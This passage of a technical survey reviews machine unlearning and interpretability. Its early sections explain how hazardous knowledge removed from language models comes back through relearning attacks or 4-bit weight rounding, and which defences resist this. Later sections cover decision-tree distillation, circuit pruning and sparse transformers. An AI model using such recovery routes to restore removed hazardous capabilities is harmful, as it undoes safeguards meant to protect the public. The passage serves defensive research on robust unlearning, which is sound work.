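Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on. The table shows how well the model recovered from different amounts of damage.

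| Damage (α) | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. In the small models, repairing damage of α = 0.6 took about 35% of the training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma, 20% would be 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what Lee and colleagues used. They expect AI companies to have enough data and compute for this, which is plausible, but their experiments do not show that the strong settings would work on a model of this size.

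### Recovering facts the attacker never supplied

If an attacker trains a model on hazardous texts and its score rises, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned it from the texts. In the small settings, the oracle distinguishes these possibilities, but there is no oracle for Gemma. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a test that doesn't need one. They split the facts into two parts with as little overlap as possible and unlearned both. The attacker then trained the model on the first part, 80% of the facts, and tested it on the rest. If the model can answer questions about the second part, it probably retained that knowledge after unlearning.

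The table shows their results for cybersecurity questions from WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

| Unlearning method | MMLU | Hazardous questions, before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | not applicable |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

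After RMU, the attack recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy. MLP Breaking, which pushes a layer's outputs away from their original direction, did no better on its own.

Xiao and colleagues explain this with the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mostly changes the activations along them. Relearning also acts fastest there. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that the attacker reverses in T steps is about

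1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If the attacker reverses 95% of the change in one direction, she reverses only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the unlearning has to rely on the remaining directions. An earlier method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), filters the gradients in a similar way.

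Xiao and colleagues emphasize the rebound in accuracy, which was 17.0 points with CIR alone and 5.7 with CIR and MCU. But the model with CIR alone started below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its rebound is only a return to chance. Accuracy after the attack is a fairer comparison. CIR lowered it more, from 55.8% to 37.2%, and MCU lowered it further to 31.6%.

The combined method lowered the MMLU score by only 0.4 points and doesn't require training a new student model. Xiao and colleagues compared it with SAM but not with UNDO, which was tested on different models and against different attacks, so it isn't clear which method's removal lasts longer. Still, their results weaken the case for spending compute on distillation to remove specific facts.

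### Pruning before unlearning

In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed pruning a network before unlearning. They also tried making the network sparser during unlearning by penalizing the absolute values of the weights. The idea is that a low-compute update can come closer to the result of full retraining in a sparse network, because fewer weights have to change.

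Their work mainly concerns image classifiers and the removal of particular training records, for which the ideal is a network retrained without those records. Making a capability hard to relearn is a different goal. As the experiment with the two students shows, a model can match a retrained one in its outputs and still relearn quickly.

### How rounding brings knowledge back

Knowledge can also return without any training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with a language model trained on the Harry Potter novels. They used several methods to make it forget the novels while keeping what it knew from a fan encyclopedia about them, and then rounded its weights.

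The methods build on gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the novels, or negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats passages from the novels as answers to avoid. To protect other knowledge, either can include a penalty, which is the ordinary loss on the encyclopedia or a measure of how far the model's outputs on it diverge from the original model's. The recitation score below measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 for a perfect match.

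| Model | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 8 bits | Recitation, 4 bits | Knowledge to keep, full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gradient ascent, loss penalty | 0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, divergence penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
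| NPO, loss penalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, divergence penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

With gradient ascent and the divergence penalty, the model recited no more of the novels than a model that had never seen them, but 4-bit rounding brought most of the text back. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a rise in retained knowledge from 13% to about 89%. The two percentages appear to have different baselines. The model's score before rounding, 13.0, is 13% of the original model's full-precision score, while its score after rounding, 75.6, is 89% of the original model's 4-bit score. Measured against the full-precision score both times, the rise is from 13% to 76%. Across all the methods with a penalty, Zhang and colleagues report an average rise from 21% to 83%.

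Unlearning by gradient ascent without a penalty survived rounding only because it had destroyed the model. In three of the four methods with a penalty, rounding also raised the score for knowledge to keep, a sign that it had reversed the damage from unlearning along with the unlearning itself. In tests with news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, brought back nearly as much of the removed knowledge as simple rounding.

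Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B, and the penalties also keep the weights close to their old values. Suppose a layer's weights cover a range of 0.2 and unlearning changes one of them by 0.001. With 4 bits, the quantization levels are 0.2/15, or about 0.013, apart. If the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the change moves it across one about 8% of the time, and otherwise it rounds to the same value as before. With 8 bits, the levels are only 0.0008 apart, so the change always crosses a boundary.

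Real changes to the weights can be much smaller. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) reports an average change of 0.00003 in a 7-billion-weight model that had unlearned a set of news articles, and 83% of the weights had not changed. After 4-bit rounding, more than 99.9% of the weights were the same as in the original model after rounding.

This overlap doesn't fully explain the recovery, because it was also about 99% at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning survived. A weight that crosses a boundary moves by a full step, so a small share of the weights may be enough to preserve the unlearning. Mishra and Mehreen also computed one step size for each weight matrix or for the whole model. Many practical methods compute one for each small block of weights, which usually makes the steps finer and the overlap lower.

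Rounding a model's weights requires no hazardous data, unlike a relearning attack, so someone who downloads an unlearned model and shrinks it this way to fit on a laptop may restore the removed knowledge by accident.

### Making unlearning survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues propose larger changes to fewer weights. They compute the gradient of the unlearning loss for each module, such as an attention head, and update at most a tenth of the modules, choosing those with the largest gradients. They use a learning rate 5 to 20 times the usual 0.00001.

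For gradient ascent with the divergence penalty, this lowered the recitation score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for knowledge the model was meant to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. For NPO with the same penalty, the recitation score fell from 70.9 to 16.1, but the model could still answer questions about the novels about as well as the original model, scoring 36.9 compared with 36.8 when both were rounded.

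Mishra and Mehreen instead add a penalty to the unlearning loss that makes the model's scores for each possible token move away from the original ones:

penalty = (1/K) · Σₖ max(0, ½ − |z′ₖ − zₖ|)

K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and zₖ and z′ₖ are the scores for token k before and after unlearning. The penalty disappears when every score has moved by at least ½. They argue that such a large change in the scores requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding. This doesn't follow, because each score depends on many weights. Ten thousand changes of 0.00005 can add up to 0.5, and rounding to 4 bits could erase nearly all of them.

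The results for news articles do not support the claim that the method preserves forgetting after 4-bit rounding. The rounded model had a recitation score of 24.4 without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, across ten settings. Nine of the ten were worse than no penalty. The original model, also rounded, scored 36.2. In a second test, on tweets labelled as true or false, the penalty lowered the 4-bit score from 16.7 to 16.4. But the original model scored 16.2 before any unlearning, so there was nothing to recover by this measure.

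Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, describe a general unlearning method that could help with the conflict between large changes and preserving other knowledge. It first finds the layers that contribute most to recalling facts, then pushes their activations on unwanted material away from the original ones. Before each update, it removes most of the parts that would affect material to keep. If x is an input to a layer and Δw is the change in its weights, the layer's output stays the same whenever

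x · Δw = 0

Suppose a unit has two inputs that are always equal for material the model should retain. Changing their weights by 0.3 and −0.3 has no effect on that material, but it changes the output by 0.3 for an unwanted example with inputs of 1 and 0. Changes like these can be large without harming the rest of the model, which makes them more likely to survive rounding. In practice, wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap, so Fang and colleagues allow small effects on the retained material.

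On Qwen3-8B, their method reduced accuracy from 56.5% to 27.1% on WMDP and from 73.0% to 68.9% on MMLU. RMU reduced accuracy to 35.3% on WMDP and 60.0% on MMLU. These figures are for the unquantized model without an attack. Fang and colleagues test robustness with three attacks that don't train the model further: quantization, membership inference, and prompts designed to draw out the removed knowledge.

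Removal by distillation into a randomly initialized student should also survive rounding, because the student's weights were never close to those of the model that had the knowledge. The effect of rounding is harder to predict for UNDO at the setting used on Gemma. Shrinking every weight by a quarter also shrinks the rounding steps by a quarter, so the damaged copy rounds to the same pattern as its teacher. Only the distillation that follows could protect against rounding, and Lee and colleagues tested their models against relearning, not rounding.

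## Explaining a trained network through a smaller stand-in

Compression can also help people understand a trained network. Researchers make a smaller stand-in to study, while the original stays in use unchanged. The stand-in isn't needed for real decisions, so losing accuracy matters less than in ordinary compression, but the stand-in has to reach its answers in the same way as the original.

### Trees that imitate a network

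Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, distilled networks into decision trees small enough to read. Their algorithm, TREPAN, needs only the network's answers:

1. Have the network classify the training examples, and start with a tree that has a single node.
2. Expand the node with the highest value of reach · (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
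3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach this node, invent more. Draw each feature's value at random from its distribution in the training data, respecting the tests higher up in the tree, and have the network classify the results.
4. Add the test that best separates the network's answers. It can be a single condition or a rule such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree has 15 tests or each leaf almost certainly contains only one class.

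In step 2, a node that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 90%, scores 0.04. A node that 10% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 0.05, so it comes first. The invented examples in step 3 help with the lower parts of the tree, where an ordinary tree learner has few examples left.

The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
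|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks and averaged 9 to 12 tests. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units.

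On promoters, the tree is right more often than it agrees with the network. There are only two possible answers, so the two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The network is wrong on 9.4% of examples and the tree on 12.4%, and they disagree on 14.3%, so they are both wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2, or about 3.8%. The tree therefore reproduces only about 40% of the network's mistakes, compared with about 90% for heart disease, and would be a poor guide to why the network misclassifies a piece of DNA.

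Trees that test one feature at a time work badly on images, where a single pixel means little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let each node look at the whole image. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

p = σ(β · (x·w + b))

where x is the image, w is a learned filter with one weight per pixel, b is a constant, β controls how decisive the node is, and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed list of class probabilities. The tree's answer comes from the leaf it is most likely to reach, and the explanation is the series of filters on the way there. In one tree for handwritten digits, a node that only had to separate 3s from 8s looked for ink in the two places where closing the ends of a 3 makes an 8.

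On MNIST, the network was 99.2% accurate. A tree with eight levels reached 94.5% when trained on the true labels and 96.8% when trained on a mixture of those labels and the network's probabilities. On a set of letters described by simple measurements, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, but the ensemble of networks it learned from reached 95.9%.

Frosst and Hinton do not report how often the tree and the network agree. On the letters, the ensemble was wrong on 4.1% of test examples and the tree on 19.0%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 14.9%. Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree in place of the network, as in VIPER, when people need an explanation for each decision. They do not offer the tree as an account of the network's reasoning, and write that it "works in a completely different way".

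Distillation into trees may also be slow for large problems. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially. However, the algorithm needs access to the network's internals and assumes that the network's activations already encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Suppose a network approves a loan whenever the applicant's debt is less than half their income, regardless of whether they own a home. It makes the following decisions for 200 applicants.

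| | Network approves | Network refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 95 | 5 |
| Rents | 5 | 95 |

A tree learner that tests one feature at a time may find that home ownership predicts the network's answers better than debt or income alone. The resulting tree has one test, "Does the applicant own a home?", and agrees with the network on 190 of the 200 applicants, or 95%. But the tree is completely wrong as an explanation, because changing only the home ownership entry in every record changes all of the tree's answers and none of the network's. Agreement then falls to 5%.

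TREPAN would probably avoid this mistake. It would add 800 invented applicants to the 200 real ones and draw their debt, income and home ownership separately, so home ownership would not help predict the network's answer among the invented applicants. However, the tree would use some of its few tests on unrealistic applicants. An auditor can use this method only if they can query the network.

### Auditing a score from outside

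Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, studied this more restricted situation. Courts, police forces and lenders use risk scores whose formulas are often secret. An auditor may have only a list of people with their features, their scores, and what they later did. Tan and colleagues train two models on such a list. The mimic model predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts what happened. Both have the form

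prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each hᵢ is a curve showing how much one feature adds, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Because both models are sums, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for age, say, from the other's and see where the score gives an age group more or less risk than the outcomes justify.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a published formula for how likely a person stopped by the New York police is to have a weapon. It adds three points for a suspicious object and one each for the sight or sound of criminal activity and a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave zero to every other feature. For a Chicago police score, they gave the mimic model 16 features, and it relied only on the eight that the police say they use.

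The method worked much less well on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The mimic model's root-mean-square error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If all ten scores were equally common, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.9. More flexible models did no better, and adding 3,000 people to the training data lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues found that the mimic and outcome models tended to make large errors on the same people, which suggests that COMPAS uses information missing from the data.

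The COMPAS mimic model gave African Americans higher risk, and Caucasians lower risk, than the outcomes justified. This describes how the scores vary with race in the data, but it does not show that COMPAS takes race as an input. Tan and colleagues point out that a model without access to race can learn the same pattern from correlated features, and they include race in the mimic model partly to detect this. The result helps a reader who wants to know whom the score disadvantages, but it can mislead one who wants to know how the score works because, as with home ownership, the mimic model may attribute to race an effect that COMPAS gets from other features.

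### Learning which parts to keep

A pruned copy of the network is a closer stand-in than a tree because it consists of the network's own weights. To find a circuit, researchers usually freeze the weights and learn a mask for each part, as in adversarial neuron pruning. A mask of 1 keeps the part and a mask of 0 deletes it.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) uses masks to find out what grammatical information BERT encodes. The usual method, called probing, trains a small extra network to predict grammatical information from BERT's activations, but the extra network may learn the grammar by itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a part of BERT that does the task, adding only a simple output layer.

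Gradient descent can't switch a mask directly from 1 to 0, so each mask has a trainable number θ and some random noise:

S = σ( (ln(U/(1 − U)) + θ) / β )

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·S − 0.1))

U is a random number between 0 and 1, β sets how sharp the switch is, and Z is the mask. Stretching S slightly and cutting off the ends lets Z be exactly 0 or 1. With β = 1 and U = 0.5, a θ of 3 gives Z = 1, a θ of 0 gives 0.5, and a θ of −3 gives 0. Training minimizes

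task loss + λ · (expected share of masks that are not zero)

Each part kept adds a small penalty, so a part stays only if removing it would raise the task loss by more than that penalty. A larger λ therefore gives a smaller circuit. After the masks are trained, a threshold sets each one to 0 or 1, as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes.

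Cao and colleagues repeated the search on copies of BERT with random weights, which encode no grammar. The table gives the scores of the subnetworks they found.

| Task | Trained BERT | Layers randomized, word vectors kept | Everything randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| Sentence structure | 86.9% | 54.3% | 39.8% |
| Names of people, places and organizations | 87.9% | 68.1% | 30.8% |

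On trained BERT, an extra network with one hidden layer scored lower than the masks, for example 76.7% for sentence structure. On the fully randomized model, it scored 53.3% for names while the masks scored 30.8%, so the extra network had learned more of that task by itself. When only the layers were randomized, the two methods scored about the same.

The right-hand column also shows that choosing which random weights to keep with a mask, and training an output layer, was enough to label 71.5% of words with the right part of speech. Finding a subnetwork that does a task therefore does not prove that the original network did it that way, or at all. The subnetwork is more likely to mislead when the mask is trained to produce right answers, as it is here, than when it is trained to reproduce the original network's answers.

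### Pruning the connections

Later methods prune connections between parts of the network instead of weights or units. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each part adds its output to a running total that all later parts read. Researchers can treat the link from part 4 to part 9 as one connection, or edge, and cut it without affecting what other parts read from part 4.

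According to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), ACDC (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tests edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal has an effect below a threshold. A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates all the effects at once from gradients. But an edge's effect depends on which other edges remain. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone changes almost nothing. ACDC would delete one and then keep the other, because removing the second would now have a larger effect. A method that scores both in advance may delete both.

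Bhaskar and colleagues learn masks for all the edges together. For each sentence, they prepare an altered version with a different right answer. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana", and other names would change that. The input to part i is then

Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ ]

where yⱼ is part j's output on the real sentence, ỹⱼ is its output on the altered one, and zⱼᵢ is the mask for the edge from j to i. Training minimizes

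KL(full model, circuit) + λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. The other terms push s, the share of deleted edges, towards a target t, and the program adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ during training to maintain that push.

The table shows results on sentences of this kind for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 200 examples and 96.6% of the edges removed.

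| Method | Divergence from full model | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so neither ACDC's nor EAP's circuit was useful at this size. The methods' results were closer on simpler tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from known programs, for which the correct circuits are known, and it recovered both circuits exactly.

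Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, on expressions such as "(not False) and True". A circuit of 1,041 edges was 79.3% accurate, compared with 82.0% for the full model. The two gave the same answer on only 90% of the questions, so the circuit got some right that the full model got wrong. A circuit of this size is still hard to read, and they managed to analyse only a small region of it.

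### What replaces a deleted part

When researchers remove part of a network, later parts still need an input, so the researchers have to choose a value to replace the missing output. For example, the removed part might have output 12 on the sentence under study, 8 on an altered version of it, and 10 on average.

| Replacement | Value | Information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including the part that is the same for all sentences |
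| Mean | 10 | Whatever distinguishes this sentence from the average one |
| Output on another input | 8 | Whatever distinguishes the two sentences |

Cao and colleagues set removed parts to zero. If a part always outputs about 10, this can make it look important only because later parts rely on that level. Replacing the output with its mean keeps the level, but the part may never produce that value. A unit that always outputs either 0 or 20 has a mean of 10, so later parts would again receive a value they never normally get from it.

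Edge Pruning replaces the value of a cut connection with its value on another input, so the network gets numbers it might really encounter. But the circuit then contains only parts whose output differs between the two inputs. If both sentences end where a name should follow, a part that detects this gives the same output on both, and cutting it has no effect. The circuit leaves it out, although the model may need it to produce a name at all. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, note that swapping the names can make different attention heads look necessary than changing the sentence template does. Each replacement tests something different, so the model's behaviour can't settle which one is right.

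### Breaking up the weights

All of these methods keep or delete parts that the architecture provides. A single unit or attention head may do several unrelated jobs, however, so a circuit made of such parts can include a lot that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Parameter decomposition looks for better parts by writing the weights as a sum:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The weight matrix W can be written as a sum of components in many ways. Braun and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing the components that make the network's behaviour short to describe, and Bushnaq and colleagues developed related methods in 2025 and 2026. Any one input should need only a few components. If there are 1,000 components and an input uses five, about 50 bits are enough to identify them. Simple components shorten the description further. A component that is the product of a column of 3,072 numbers and a row of 768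 takes 3,840 numbers to write down, compared with about 2.4 million for a full matrix of that size.

Finding such a sum requires a long optimization. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a cheaper method from ordinary model compression. They approximate each matrix by the product of two sparse ones, W ≈ A·B, and minimize

average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sample inputs h, with at most K nonzero weights in A and B

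Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that computes one number from some of the inputs and adds it to some of the outputs. Researchers can keep or switch off these units like any other part.

On one matrix of the smallest GPT-2 model, the method came close to the original's predictions after a few thousand tokens of sample text, while the methods that train a replacement needed about a million. At equal accuracy, its circuits had fewer connections on all four tasks, and the result was similar for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorizations with dense A and B. As expected, their circuits needed more connections, since a single dense unit in the GPT-2 matrix already has 3,840.

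"Sparse" is relative here. In the main GPT-2 comparison, A and B together had half as many nonzero weights as W. If they formed about 768 units, as in another experiment in the paper, each unit still had roughly 1,500 connections on average.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the model was harder because the errors accumulated. Yan and colleagues then trained the remaining weights to predict text, which lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. This made the stand-in a better language model but not necessarily a better explanation of the original, since the training didn't reward it for computing its predictions the same way.

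Explaining a network may not always require new units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 of a language model's ordinary MLP neurons are enough to control whether its verbs agree with their subjects.

### Sufficiency, necessity and intervention

Yan and colleagues measure a circuit with two standard tests. Q is how much higher the right answers score than the wrong ones, on average.

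sufficiency = Q(only the circuit left on) / Q(everything on)

necessity = Q(everything on) − Q(only the circuit switched off)

If the lead is 4.0 with the whole sparse replacement running, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.5 without the circuit, sufficiency is 90% (3.6/4.0) and necessity is 3.5 (4.0 − 0.5). Because the baseline is the sparse replacement, a sufficiency of 100% would show that the circuit matches the replacement, not that it matches the original model.

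Each test can mislead when parts of a network duplicate or depend on each other. Suppose a behaviour involves two parts, A and B, and a researcher proposes A as the circuit.

| How the network uses A and B | Only A left on | Only A switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains |
| Both are needed | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears |

Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, contribute to a behaviour, but an explanation names only A. If either part is enough to produce the behaviour, A passes the sufficiency test, which keeps only A, but fails the necessity test, which switches A off. If both parts are needed, A passes the necessity test but fails the sufficiency test. Running both tests therefore shows that the explanation is incomplete in either case. But a circuit can pass both tests and still contain useless parts. The whole network,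 for example, always passes both. The necessity test also can't distinguish a part that carries out the behaviour from one that the model needs for everything it does. Researchers can check for this by measuring whether switching the circuit off also harms other tasks.

Neither test checks the steps inside the circuit. Suppose a network first computes u = (a and b), and then v = (u and c). A stand-in that computes v = (a and b and c) in one step gives the same answer for all eight inputs. The two differ only when someone intervenes on u. With a = 0 and c = 1, forcing u to 1 makes the network output 1, but the stand-in has no u to change and still outputs 0.

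The search for short explanations can cause this kind of error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies a popular type of stand-in, which replaces a model's MLP layers with a larger set of features, few of them active at once. In a small logical model whose true steps were known, the stand-in matched the model's output but rewrote chains of several steps as sums of single steps. The penalty for using many features encouraged this, because skipping a step can save a feature. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but two versions of the method sometimes gave sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

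The best check for this is to intervene on an intermediate step. When a model names the capital of the state that a city is in, it might look up the state first or go straight from city to capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. A successful intervention is still not conclusive, because an artificial value can act through a path the model does not normally use, and researchers can only try some of the possible values.

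### When the method decides the result

Researchers also compare circuits, for instance to see whether two models solve a task the same way. Sheng and Fu tested how much such comparisons depend on the method. They trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model trained with 75% of its weights held at zero.

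They listed the ten attention heads most involved in each circuit and measured the overlap as

(heads on both lists) / (heads on either list)

The average overlap was 0.67, about what two lists with eight heads in common would give. This made the models seem to share most of their mechanism, but it came mostly from how the program broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the program took the lowest-numbered ones first, which filled both lists with the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores had not changed. A separate analysis without ties gave 0.006, about the same as for heads picked at random.

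Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections and found an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. The two models were trained separately and may work differently, so low overlap by itself does not mean that the extraction failed. A more worrying problem is that an arbitrary rule for ties could change the result from "almost nothing in common" to "mostly the same". Sheng and Fu also cite a 2026 study that found several structurally different circuits for the same task in one language model, each of them faithful by the usual tests.

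Sheng and Fu's ranking of differently trained models by circuit size was more stable. It stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads in another way. They also switched off the parts of the sparse model that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its simpler steps. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simpler steps stayed above 99%. These parts therefore mattered specifically for combining steps, though much more for some tasks than for others.

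Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, which threshold they used, how they broke ties, and how much overlap to expect by chance. The chance level matters even for repeated extractions from one model, which overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped almost as much, by 0.75 to 0.77.

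## Training networks sparse so that people can read them

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that pruning a network after it has learned its task does little to make it easier to understand. Keeping a network sparse while it learns works better, but such networks are small and need a great deal of compute for what they can do. The circuits that researchers find in them also may not match how the networks work.

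### Pruning a finished network

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted the units in the image classifier ResNet-50 that respond to something people can name. For each unit, they marked the parts of many images where its activation was unusually high. They compared these areas with areas labelled as particular colours, textures, objects and scenes, and measured the overlap as the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

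A unit counted as interpretable if its overlap with some label was above 0.05, which is a generous standard. Suppose a unit responds to 1,000 pixels of an image, a dog covers 3,000, and 400 are in both areas. The overlap is 400/3,600, or 0.11, so it counts as a dog unit.

They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until more than 90% of the weights were gone, and then fell along with accuracy. Individual units changed more than the total did. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognized the same concept, so only about 55% of the originally interpretable units had kept their concept.

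*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) found no significant relation between pruning and interpretability in GoogLeNet, another image classifier (correlation 0.092). It scored interpretability by how well example images show what activates a unit. Networks with an accuracy of about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, could still score highly, which is a serious weakness of the measure. For example, a network that sorted images only by colour would have very predictable units but be useless as a classifier.

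In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) used attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer, to measure how much of that contribution came from the object in the image. They found "sweet spots", where accuracy and the maps both improved, at 15% sparsity in ResNet18 and 25.8% in ResNet50, but none in the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They concluded that pruning generally makes networks less interpretable. The sweet spots are weak evidence of a benefit, because a search over many sparsity levels and several scores is likely to find a few joint improvements by chance.

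### Keeping a network sparse while it learns

All these networks first learned with all their weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models with very few. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the model.

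A zeroed weight can return if its next update makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept, so the model's connections can keep changing during training. Ordinary pruning is limited to the connections that a dense network has already learned.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to reduce superposition. In superposition, a network is thought to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for several concepts. If a unit has only a few connections, spreading a concept over many units uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

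Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or with `+=` if it was defined as a string.

For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each deleted part with its mean activation. On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit in a sparse model severely harmed the model's performance on the task.

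Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting edges, which are nonzero weights between two parts of a circuit. If a circuit has five neurons and ten inputs, a dense model has 50 edges between them, while a sparse model with the same neurons and inputs may have only five. A circuit with fewer edges is easier to trace, but it does not necessarily have fewer parts.

Making a model sparser at a fixed size produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

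### How one model closes a string

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, some of it removing leftover parts by hand. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where the model reads from or writes to the running total that all later layers share.

The circuit uses one attention head, which works with three kinds of numbers. The current token has a query, and each token in the text so far has a key and a value. The head compares the query with the keys to decide how much attention to pay to each token, and then takes the weighted average of the values. The circuit works in two steps:

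1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
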